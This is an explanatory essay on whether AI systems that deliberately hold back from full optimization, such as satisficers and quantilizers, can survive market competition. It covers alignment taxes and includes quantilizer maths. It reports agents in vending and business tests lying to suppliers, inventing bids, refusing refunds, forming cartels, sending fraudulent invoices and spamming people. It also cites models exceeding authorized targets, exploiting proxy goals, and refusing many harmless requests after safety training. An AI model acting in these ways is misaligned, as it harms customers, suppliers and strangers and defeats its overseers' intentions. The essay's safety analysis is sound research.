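# The competitive cost of AI systems that hold back from full optimization

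## Restrained optimizers and the objection from competition

A restrained optimizer is an AI system whose developers keep it from pursuing its objective as far as it could. They might have it stop once it reaches a set target, or pick at random among fairly good plans instead of always taking the best one. They might also limit how much risk it takes or how far ahead it plans. AI safety researchers have proposed such designs for more than a decade, mostly because they worry that people rarely manage to write down exactly what they want, and that a capable system may do serious damage if it fully optimizes a slightly wrong goal.

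The usual reply is the objection from competition. A system that holds back will presumably achieve less than one that doesn't, so customers will prefer the rival product, and developers who expect this won't build the restrained one. The objection combines a claim about engineering with claims about what buyers notice and how markets work, and any of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

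### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

Suppose the owner of a small shop gives an AI agent control of the shop's email, prices and supplier accounts, and asks it to raise sales. The agent can come up with many plans. It could discount slow stock or write to former customers. It could also email every address it can find forty times a day, or invoice people who never bought anything. For each plan, the agent predicts next month's sales as the shop's books will record them.

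That number is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximates what the owner wants. The owner presumably also wants to keep the shop's customers and stay out of court, and the sales figure doesn't measure either.

A maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, represents this as arg max, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. This definition has no threshold above which a score is high enough, so an AI that maximizes expected sales would choose fraud with predicted sales of $50,001 over a discount with predicted sales of $50,000.

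A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 10% above last month's sales, it could settle for either the discount or the fraud, since both clear it. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Mild optimization* distinguishes two ways of capping a task, using the example of an agent told to paint one car pink. A designer can cap the goal, so that the agent scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This agent is still a maximizer and has a reason to keep going, because a 0.9999 chance of a pink car beats a 0.999 chance. Or the designer can cap the search, so that any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 will do. This agent can stop early, but nothing stops it from choosing an extreme plan that scores 0.99999999 or a plan that hands the job to a maximizer.

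People usually hope for something looser, which the same entry calls mild optimization. The agent paints the car and stops, because it wasn't optimizing very hard. In the shop, a mild optimizer would run a decent promotion and stop there. This describes the behaviour designers want but not how to get it.

The quantilizer is a more exact proposal. It picks at random from the top fraction q of options drawn from a base distribution, meaning some ordinary range of behaviour. For the shop, the base distribution might be the plans that human shop managers tend to propose. The agent ranks those plans by predicted sales, keeps the top tenth, and draws one. Few managers would think of invoicing strangers, so that plan makes up only a very small part of the top tenth even if it ranks first. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on the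 idea, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It also concedes that such agents seem likely to reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable AI, which is roughly the starting point of the objection from competition.

The Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind a separate proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train such an AI is an open problem. Evidence about how a quantilizer would fare in a market must therefore be indirect.

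### Why anyone would want restraint

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example of a proxy going wrong, in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The same arithmetic applies to three plans for the shop.

| Plan | Share of base distribution | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
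| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score here is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature on which the exploit does very well. The proxy looks fine on ordinary samples because it ranks the sound plan above the mediocre one and the exploit rarely comes up. But a maximizer picks the exploit every time. This is overoptimization, where the system optimizes the proxy so hard that the real result gets worse.

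A quantilizer that draws from the top half of the same distribution takes the sound plan 96% of the time, because that half consists of the exploit's 2% and 48 percentage points of the sound plan. Its average proxy score is 0.62, against 0.64 for the maximizer, and its average true acceptability is 0.88, against 0.4. Someone comparing the two systems by proxy score alone would conclude that restraint had made the product slightly worse. The outcome depends on the cutoff, however, since a quantilizer that draws from only the top 2% takes the exploit every time, as the maximizer does.

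*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition under which a maximizer is safe. Suppose the proxy never differs from the true value by more than some amount ε on any plan the agent could choose. Then maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value, because at worst the proxy overrates the chosen plan by ε and underrates the best plan by ε. If the shop's books misstate the worth of every possible plan by at most $100, a maximizer costs the owner no more than $200, and restraint would hardly be worthwhile. The condition is hard to establish because it covers every plan. The owner can check the books against plans shopkeepers have already tried, but the error may be far larger on plans that only an extensive search would find.

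Some researchers expect the problem to grow as agents become more capable, because more capable agents search harder. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based goal brings about catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software behind an energy grid. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. They also show that limiting capability by the right amount can produce valuable results, not just harmless ones. The theorem applies to a model in which the goal stays fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that developers can often repair a goal once they see it misfire. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues less formally for a similar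 view, though it claims only that under strong optimization it is "plausibly" the default for real utility to fall as the proxy rises.

Agents already run shops, at least in tests. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the research group Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and must earn as much as possible by running a vending machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models in its title deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. It also refused customers refunds. The score is the final bank balance, so a successful lie raises it, with no deduction for dishonesty.

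Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a cruder version with real money. Seven agents each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. The experiment is poor evidence of overoptimization, because revenue, the proxy, stayed at zero and almost every agent spent most of its time asleep. It does show that an open-ended instruction to make money permits plans that most owners would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

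### Two reasons to stop at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon popularized the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", before the debate over restrained AI systems began. It describes a search that ends at a good-enough solution. Computer scientists often use satisficing simply because it takes less computation. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) point out in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* that a system which must finish a job within its battery life doesn't need the plan that uses the least battery.

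They work this out for games on a graph, in which one player tries to keep a running cost down and the other tries to drive it up. The optimizing problem is to find the exact best cost, while the satisficing problem is only to decide whether a player can keep the cost below a threshold. When future costs shrink by a whole-number factor at each step, the standard optimizing method takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions between them, while their satisficing method takes time proportional to the sum of the two. For a game with 1,000 states and 5,000 transitions, that is 5 million steps against 6,000, leaving constants aside. When they simply adapted the standard optimizing method to the satisficing problem, its worst-case running time stayed the same.

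Stopping early for this reason is profitable for the system's owner, and AI companies already sell it as a feature. Anthropic lets users of its Claude models choose an effort level, and at lower settings the model responds faster and uses up the user's allowance more slowly. The vending simulation allows a rough price comparison. Andon Labs paid $810 in fees to run OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year and $104 to run the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which earned 93% as much. Subtracting the fees from the earnings would shrink Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. Competition is a large part of why this sort of moderation exists, so there is no need to worry that competition will drive it out.

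Holding back for safety is different. If the shop's agent has already thought of the invoice scheme and predicts that it will work, turning it down gives up the revenue and saves no computation. This benefits the strangers who would have received the invoices. It also benefits the owner if the scheme would have led to lost customers or a lawsuit, so the owner then has selfish reasons to want the restraint. The competitive question arises mainly when the harm falls entirely on other people, because the owner then loses revenue and gets nothing in return.

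A system can also be cheap without being restrained in this second sense. GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model, sent suppliers false price quotes and kept goods it had never paid for. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra, the more expensive one, never lied.

### The premises of the objection

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Restraint lowers performance.
2. Buyers or developers notice the loss and care about it.
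3. Competition is strong enough to displace whoever bears the loss.

Therefore developers will either not build restrained systems or abandon them after losing customers to competitors. The argument needs all three premises, and how strong each must be depends on the others. Even inattentive buyers in a market with little competition may leave if restraint halves performance, but a 1% loss would drive buyers away only if they were watching closely and had a better alternative.

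Premise 1 is false if a restrained system does at least as well as a maximizer on the things its users want. The vending results are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance," reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and earned less. However, Opus 4.8 was also easy for hostile counterparts to exploit, which alone could explain its lower earnings. Its successor, Opus 5, made $11,182, then a record, while inventing supplier bids and ignoring customer complaints, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That result seems to support the premise, but GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* (September 2026) with about $15,500, earned without such lying. These models differ in much besides honesty, so a proper test would run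 the same model with and without a restraint. Honesty is also narrower than restrained optimization, since a model can be truthful and still try to maximize profit.

When most of the available bets lose money, an agent that makes fewer of them also does better than its competitors. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five companies, and all fifteen lost money. OpenAI's model sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, compared with roughly $203 for Anthropic's and $256 for Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, attributes this to the model barely trying; it spent just $65 per business on advertising. No one designed this low spending as restraint, and 77 hours is a short time to run a company.

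Premise 2 is false if buyers can't detect the loss, don't mind it, or want restraint enough to make up for it. For most everyday purposes, buyers may already be unable to detect the difference between neighbouring models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that for "a thousand household uses" Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Opus 5.5, though it will be for long or difficult tasks. Developers also seem to think restraint sells. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. But the same announcement presents Astra as the world's most intelligent model, so its customers, unlike the buyers the objection concerns, didn't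 have to give up any performance to get the better behaviour.

Premise 3 is false if developers who bear the loss can stay in business, or if their rivals have to accept the same limits. The only shop in town can turn down the invoice scheme and stay open. A shop on thin margins that turns it down may not last the year if a nearby competitor's agent accepts it, unless the police investigate the competitor.

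## The alignment tax and how far the comparison fits

AI safety researchers usually call the loss in premise 1 an alignment tax, meaning the performance lost, or the extra money or time spent, when building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. The comparison is useful because people have measured alignment taxes, whereas nobody has offered a quantilizer for sale. But most of the measurements come from training language models to refuse harmful requests, which isn't the same as limiting how hard a system optimizes.

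Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, and notes that he credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano explained that someone might compromise on safety because of a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all its performance, and the choice is between an unaligned AI and no useful AI. According to the entry, real cases probably fall in between. The shop's agent would have no alignment tax if its limits excluded only plans the owner would have rejected anyway, and nearly the maximum if the limits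 were so tight that it never sent an email.

The same entry credits Christiano with two responses. Developers and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers don't mind it. Reducing the tax weakens premise 1 of the objection from competition, while accepting it requires premise 2 or 3 to be false.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) questions whether zero is the lowest possible alignment tax, since some alignment work makes systems more useful. A reader objected that this stretches the definitions, and that it would be more accurate to say some techniques invented for alignment also improve capabilities. Which description is right makes little difference to a developer deciding what to sell.

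### What kind of cost restraint is

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while working on safety at OpenAI, defines a performance tax as a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the money and effort that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is safe enough to release. Leike's examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Leike guessed that developing it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, but about three months by the time Leike wrote, because the team could reuse data and code.

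Restraint would mostly impose a performance tax. Once a developer has a working method, changing a target score or the fraction q takes almost no time or money. Finding the method takes more of both, and for quantilizers and risk-averse AI most of that work has yet to be done.

Leike also proposes a way to put a price on lost performance, which is to ask how much extra computing the aligned model needs to catch up. A model that must always make two attempts and keep the better one pays a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it makes 30% more attempts overall. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the attempt that the model would have made anyway.)

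This works poorly for restrained optimizers, because extra attempts can undo the restraint and bring the system closer to a maximizer. In the earlier example with three plans, a quantilizer that draws from the top half picks the rare exploit 4% of the time. Suppose its owner tries to make up for the lower proxy score by running it ten times and keeping the plan that scores highest. The exploit outscores the sound plan, so the owner keeps it whenever it turns up at least once, which happens in about 34% of such batches.

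*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers the same costs in terms of a contest between systems. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it can be ready about as soon. Which of these matters depends on the contest. In one scenario Kokotajlo imagines, the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself very rapidly and gives its owners a decisive advantage, so a project that takes 100 days longer loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price.

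One of the designs Kokotajlo considers is impact regularization, a form of restraint that modifies an AI so that it deliberately avoids having a big effect on the world. Kokotajlo rates it as cost-competitive and fairly date-competitive, and expects it to perform well enough in an economy that billions of AI agents gradually come to dominate. It would do very badly in a long struggle between powerful factions, because an adviser to a world leader has to be able to change things. Kokotajlo calls these judgments "mere hot takes", but they show why a single figure for the cost of restraint would be misleading, since an agent that avoids big effects may still be perfectly good at tasks such as reordering a shop's stock.

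Kokotajlo also doubts that unscrupulous systems would gain much. If they gain only a little, safer systems would be at risk only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. But small differences can add up over a long contest.

### What safety training has cost

OpenAI observed a performance tax while training the first version of InstructGPT. According to Leike, the model got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation, and mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in repaired most of the damage. Customers didn't seem to mind. In human evaluations on prompts from OpenAI's own users, people preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. So the tax was positive on some benchmarks but negative for most uses, although Leike warns that the comparison leaves out any tax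 from refusing legitimate requests.

The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal. The share of harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a broader set of mathematics problems fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary model from which s1.1-32B had been built scored 40.8%, so the model lost more accuracy in safety training than the reasoning training had added. By Leike's categories, the performance tax was very large, while the development tax was close to zero because the safety training took only ten minutes on eight GPUs.

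SafeChain, a dataset with longer reasoning before each refusal, reduced accuracy less, to 56.3%, but left the rate of harmful answers at 30.8%. A higher alignment tax did not reliably make models safer. Another model, LIMO32B, lost 8 percentage points on the science test after SafeChain training, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Later work suggests that much of it came from the training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose reasoning ability when they learn from examples in another model's style. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words and kept the original when the rewrite failed a quality check.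 On a 7-billion-parameter model with the same kind of flat refusals, training on the original examples cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones cut it to 48.7%. The average safety score was 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewritten ones. With another, more carefully reasoned dataset, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points, so style can't be the whole explanation.

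*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the conflict more directly. At each training step, the method calculates one adjustment to the model that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would worsen reasoning and applies the rest. Average benchmark scores hardly changed, at least in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

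| Study | Model size | Safety training | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Flat refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Refusals with longer reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Flat refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Flat refusals, rewritten by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
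| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Conflicting part removed | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Conflicting part removed | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The studies used different tests, so only the change within each row is of much use. The last two rows also make the method look slightly better than it is, because Sun and colleagues trained on mathematics and code alongside the safety examples, then compared the result with a model that had no such training. Gains from the mathematics and code training may hide some of the tax.

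Safety training had a larger drawback outside the benchmarks. Sun and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It refused 4.67% of them before safety training and 47.67% afterwards. Its safety scores after training match those of the version in the table, so this is apparently the same model that lost less than a point on benchmarks. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced false refusals to 22.33% but lowered the safety scores by a few points.

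Even counting refusals misses part of the tax. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large open models with copies they had modified to remove the tendency to refuse. They gave both versions harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in six languages and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. On two of the three sets of prompts, the judge preferred the modified version more often than differences in refusal rates could explain. The original safety-trained models complied, but their answers tended to be less practical and less complete. The loss of helpfulness was generally greater in languages other than English.

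These results bear on premise 2 as well as premise 1. A buyer who looks only at benchmark scores would notice no loss from Sun and colleagues' training, and one who also counted refusals would still miss the thinner answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, recommends measuring safety, user preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that some loss is unavoidable. The same approach would be sensible for restrained optimizers, since a vending agent's bank balance is also only a single measure.

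### Whether a small tax is fatal

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, particularly for models accessed through an API, because customers can switch suppliers so easily. In *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that people make such claims too freely, and gives four reasons.

Millidge first argues that constraints often create value. After its initial training, a language model can produce a huge range of text, most of it useless to a business. Companies narrow that range by training the model on instructions and on answers that people have rated highly, and customers buy the narrower model. They will often give up some generality for reliability. A commenter added that robots and self-driving cars are worthless if the damage they cause costs more than they earn.

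This seems right, but in all of these examples the constraint benefits the buyer. Instruction training moves a model toward what its customers asked for, and a company whose robot smashes the stock has to pay for the damage. Refusing the invoice scheme may help only the strangers, who don't choose the product.

Millidge also argues that some capabilities have no buyers. In the stock example of a runaway AI, it kills everybody so that it can fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No company today would pay extra for an AI that plans that far ahead, so removing this ability would cost developers almost nothing. Commenters replied that nobody had shown how to impose such a limit, and that an AI with a three-month plan might still do a great deal of damage to keep people from interfering with it. Another pointed out that longer planning is valuable all the way from minutes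 to years, so developers would have reason to keep extending it. This last reply does the most harm to the argument because it holds even if there is no market for planning billions of years ahead.

Millidge argued that a small alignment tax is intolerable only if competition is nearly perfect, and expected the market for advanced AI to consist of a few rather conservative technology companies with plenty of slack. Millidge cited OpenAI's apparent decision to hold GPT-4 for months before releasing it, and Google's many unreleased models. Millidge also predicted that the race between Google and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership would soon settle into a comfortable oligopoly. One commenter replied that the nuclear arms race took half a century to reach anything similar. Another noted that extra safety steps also create more chances to make a mistake, which is a problem even for a developer with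 no competitors.

The prediction looks too optimistic so far, since Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to take records from each other, including on the vending simulation. But the underlying point holds even without a comfortable oligopoly, as long as a firm has enough slack to survive a small loss. How small that loss must be is an empirical question.

Finally, governments can make the alignment tax mandatory for everyone. Millidge notes that they already impose similar requirements in other industries, such as nuclear power. Commenters asked what standard legislators could apply, and doubted that they would understand the subject well enough. A mandate would at least make the alignment tax more like an ordinary tax, which a firm's rivals also have to pay.

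The market hardly matters for some work. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research, whose results developers ought to share. Suppose this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system if researchers used an unaligned AI. A performance tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to 11%, which a developer might well accept. Delay would still be a problem, because the research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe. A restrained optimizer that was expensive to run but not slow could be a reasonable choice for this research, even if it would fail as a commercial product.

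### Where the comparison breaks down

A tax on training can shrink as researchers find better methods. This is roughly what happened, at least on benchmarks, between Huang and colleagues' paper in March 2025 and Sun and colleagues' in November 2026. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports another method, which adds synthetic text to the data used in a model's initial training. The method needs no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper predicts that developers will adopt safety techniques more readily when the techniques are easy to add and reduce capabilities only slightly.

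Larger models may also find the tax easier to pay. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable, but improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion on tests without worked examples. Canale then asks how much effort it takes to bring a particular risk down to a fixed level as models grow. The proposed rule is

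B(N) = a × N^α,

where B is the effort, N is the size of the model, and a and α are numbers to be measured separately for each risk. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, so safety takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to size. If α is above 1, the share keeps rising.

In a reanalysis of published data on defending text classifiers against attacks, Canale found an α of 0.60, meaning that a model ten times larger needs about four times as much defensive training. For correcting false answers in a family of open models, α was −0.05, so the effort barely changed with size. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, α was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to classify. The models were small by current standards, and in some tests the required effort grew faster among the larger models. Canale makes no claim about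 today's leading systems. The results still give some reason to hope that a training tax needn't grow as fast as the models do.

There is less reason to hope for this with a fixed limit on optimization. Suppose the shop's agent stops as soon as it has a plan that should raise sales by 10%. If the best honest plan it could have found would raise them by 12%, the owner gives up 2 percentage points. If a much better agent could find an honest plan that would raise sales by 60%, the owner gives up 50 points under the same limit. Research into better training wouldn't recover the difference, because the limit is working as its designers intended.

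A quantilizer has a similar problem if its base distribution consists of plans that human managers tend to propose. A more capable model would rank those plans better but could not search for plans that no manager would think of, while a rival maximizer could. If the base distribution came from a pretrained model's output instead, it could improve along with the model. But clever exploits might also become more common in it, in which case part of the reduction in the tax would come from weaker protection. How fast the gap between the quantilizer and the maximizer grows depends on how much of the maximizer's apparent advantage is real rather than the result of overoptimization.

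Safety training and a fixed limit also differ in how easily an owner can undo them and how much the owner stands to gain. Yoon and colleagues could remove refusals from their models by editing the weights, and Canale cites a study in which ten harmful examples were enough to remove the guardrails from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But if safety training doesn't make a model worse at ordinary work, its owner has little to gain from removing it, unless the aim is misuse. The possible gain from relaxing a fixed limit grows as models improve, and relaxing it may only require changing one setting. The shop's owner could raise the sales target in a minute, and would be most tempted to do so when the shop next door was doing better.

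## How much performance a less selective system gives up

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss satisficers and quantilizers as ways to stop an AI from exploiting flaws in its goal even when nobody can detect the exploitation. They don't expect weaker optimization to be worth the lost performance, because it "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities", but they give no figure for the loss. They also note that most designs of this kind remain untested in the most capable models of the day, and they recommend measuring the trade-offs on realistic tasks.

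A quantilizer applies the same fraction q to every task, but simple calculations suggest that it can give up anywhere from a few percent of performance to nearly all of it, depending on the task.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the quantilizer formally. Let D(a) be the probability of option a in the base distribution and U(a) its score. The threshold M is the lowest score for which the options scoring above M have a combined base probability of at most q. The quantilizer then picks option a with probability Q(a), where

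- Q(a) = D(a)/q if U(a) is above M,
- Q(a) = whatever probability remains if U(a) equals M,
- Q(a) = 0 if U(a) is below M.

In the earlier example with three plans and q = 1/2, the sound plan is at the threshold, so it gets the probability left over after the exploit. If several options tie at the threshold, Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

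No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For options above the threshold, this follows from the definition. The limit also holds for an option at the threshold, because the options at or above M have a combined base probability of at least q, so the remaining probability assigned to it is at most D(a)/q.

The limit on probabilities also limits expected harm. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from option a that the score leaves out. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all options. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, this sum is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's results, drawing from the top 10% does at most 10 times the expected harm of relying on the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. If human managers' plans for the shop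 do an average of $5 of unrecorded damage, a quantilizer that draws from their top 1% does at most $500 on average.

The approach works even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant find this appealing because a designer can specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm gets a higher average score. If each option's probability may not exceed D(a)/q, the average score is highest when the top-scoring option gets its full allowance, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer assigns probabilities this way. A method that exceeds the allowance for even one option loses the guarantee, because all the harm might lie in that option. A developer who wants the same protection while giving up less performance therefore needs some knowledge of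 where the harm lies.

The guarantee depends on the score leaving out only harm. Suppose half of the managers' plans do $1,000 of unrecorded good and the other half do $1,000 of unrecorded damage. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but the quantilizer might keep only the damaging half. Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions. The quantilizer does if unrecorded benefits have an upper limit and unrecorded harms don't. In the reverse case, the owner should either maximize or copy the base distribution, depending on the numbers. If neither has a limit, only copying has any guarantee. The shop probably fits the first case, since a plan can do far more damage than its sales figures show but is unlikely to do unlimited good that nobody records.

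### From the top 1% to the top 0.01%

Suppose two developers build quantilizers with the same base distribution. One draws from the top 1% and the other from the top 0.01%, making the second a hundred times more selective. Assume the scores are accurate, since errors in the proxy would reduce the more selective system's real advantage. The performance the first developer gives up then depends on how the scores are distributed.

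If the options' values follow a normal distribution, the average of the top fraction q is φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. If the values follow a Pareto distribution, extreme values are much more common. With an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, the share of options worth more than x is 1/x², and the average of the top fraction q is 2/√q.

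| Fraction q | Average result, normal scores (standard deviations above the mean) | Average result, Pareto scores | Upper limit on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copying) | 0 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 6.3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 63 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 200 | 1 in 100 |

If scores are normally distributed, the more cautious system achieves 2.67 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.96 for the other system, a loss of about a third. This may overstate the loss a customer would notice, because it measures only the improvement over an average plan. If the average plan brings in $50,000 a month and the standard deviation is $2,000, the two systems bring in about $55,300 and $57,900, a difference of less than 5% of total sales.

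If scores follow a Pareto distribution, the cautious system scores 20 and its rival scores 200, a loss of 90%. Such a product would survive only if its customers were very inattentive or its market were very sheltered from competition.

The last column gives the upper limit on the chance of choosing a disastrous option if one in a million options in the base distribution is disastrous. Increasing selectivity a hundredfold raises this limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, whatever the distribution of scores. So if scores are normally distributed, the rival accepts up to a hundred times the risk for about 50% more improvement. But a system reaches the upper limit only if every disastrous option scores high enough to be among those it chooses from. If an option's score is unrelated to whether it is disastrous, the chance is one in a million for both systems, and the cautious developer has given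 up performance without reducing the risk.

A true maximizer would be a tougher competitor. If it takes the best of a million options and scores are normally distributed, its expected score is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the quantilizer that draws from the top 1% still achieves 55% as much. With Pareto scores, the maximizer's expected score is about 1,770, and the quantilizer achieves roughly 1% as much. Searching a hundred times more options would add less than one standard deviation to the maximizer's result in the normal case, but would multiply it by ten in the Pareto case. How quickly the performance gap grows as rivals improve therefore also depends on the distribution.

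How much performance a less selective system gives up depends mainly on how much of the value lies in rare, exceptional options. For reordering stock or answering routine email, there are probably many plans almost as good as the best, and a quantilizer would find one of them. For choosing which start-up to fund or which molecule to develop into a drug, a few options may be worth more than all the others together. Shah and colleagues' judgement seems right for choices like these but doubtful for routine tasks. Real tasks also have limits that a Pareto distribution lacks. For example, a shop can't sell more than its town will buy. Such a limit would shrink the 90% loss, though perhaps not by much if the town is large.

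A developer may not know in advance which sort of task it has, and experimenting with q may mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant describe q as a knob that will seem to improve performance as it increases risk, until a possibly sudden failure. In the example, each reduction in q from 1% toward 0.01% would noticeably raise sales, while the growing chance of disaster would usually go undetected.

### Single steps and whole plans

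These figures are for an agent that chooses only once, but an agent that runs a shop makes many choices. A designer can limit each step separately or limit the plan as a whole, and these two limits reduce performance by very different amounts.

Suppose the agent takes 100 steps in a month. The value of each step is independent of the others and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the values add up. If the agent draws every step from the top 1% of what a manager might do, it gains an average of 2.67 per step, or 267 over the month. If it instead draws a whole month's plan from the top 1% of managers' plans, it gains an average of only 26.7, because good and bad steps mostly cancel out and the monthly total has a standard deviation of only 10. Limiting the whole plan therefore gives up 90% of the gain, even though no single step had any exceptional options. In this model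 the ratio between the two gains is the square root of the number of steps, so the limit on whole plans gives up a larger share of the gain on longer tasks.

Limiting single steps gives up less performance but protects less. Each step can become 100 times more likely, and these factors multiply, so a particular sequence of three steps can become a million times more likely. This doesn't matter if each step causes its harm separately. If each rude email annoys one customer, the total harm is still at most 100 times what a manager would cause. But some harm comes only from combinations of steps. A manager might well send a customer a reminder, so limiting single emails doesn't stop an agent from sending the same person forty reminders in a day. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where even ordinary actions tend to have very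 high or very low expected value.

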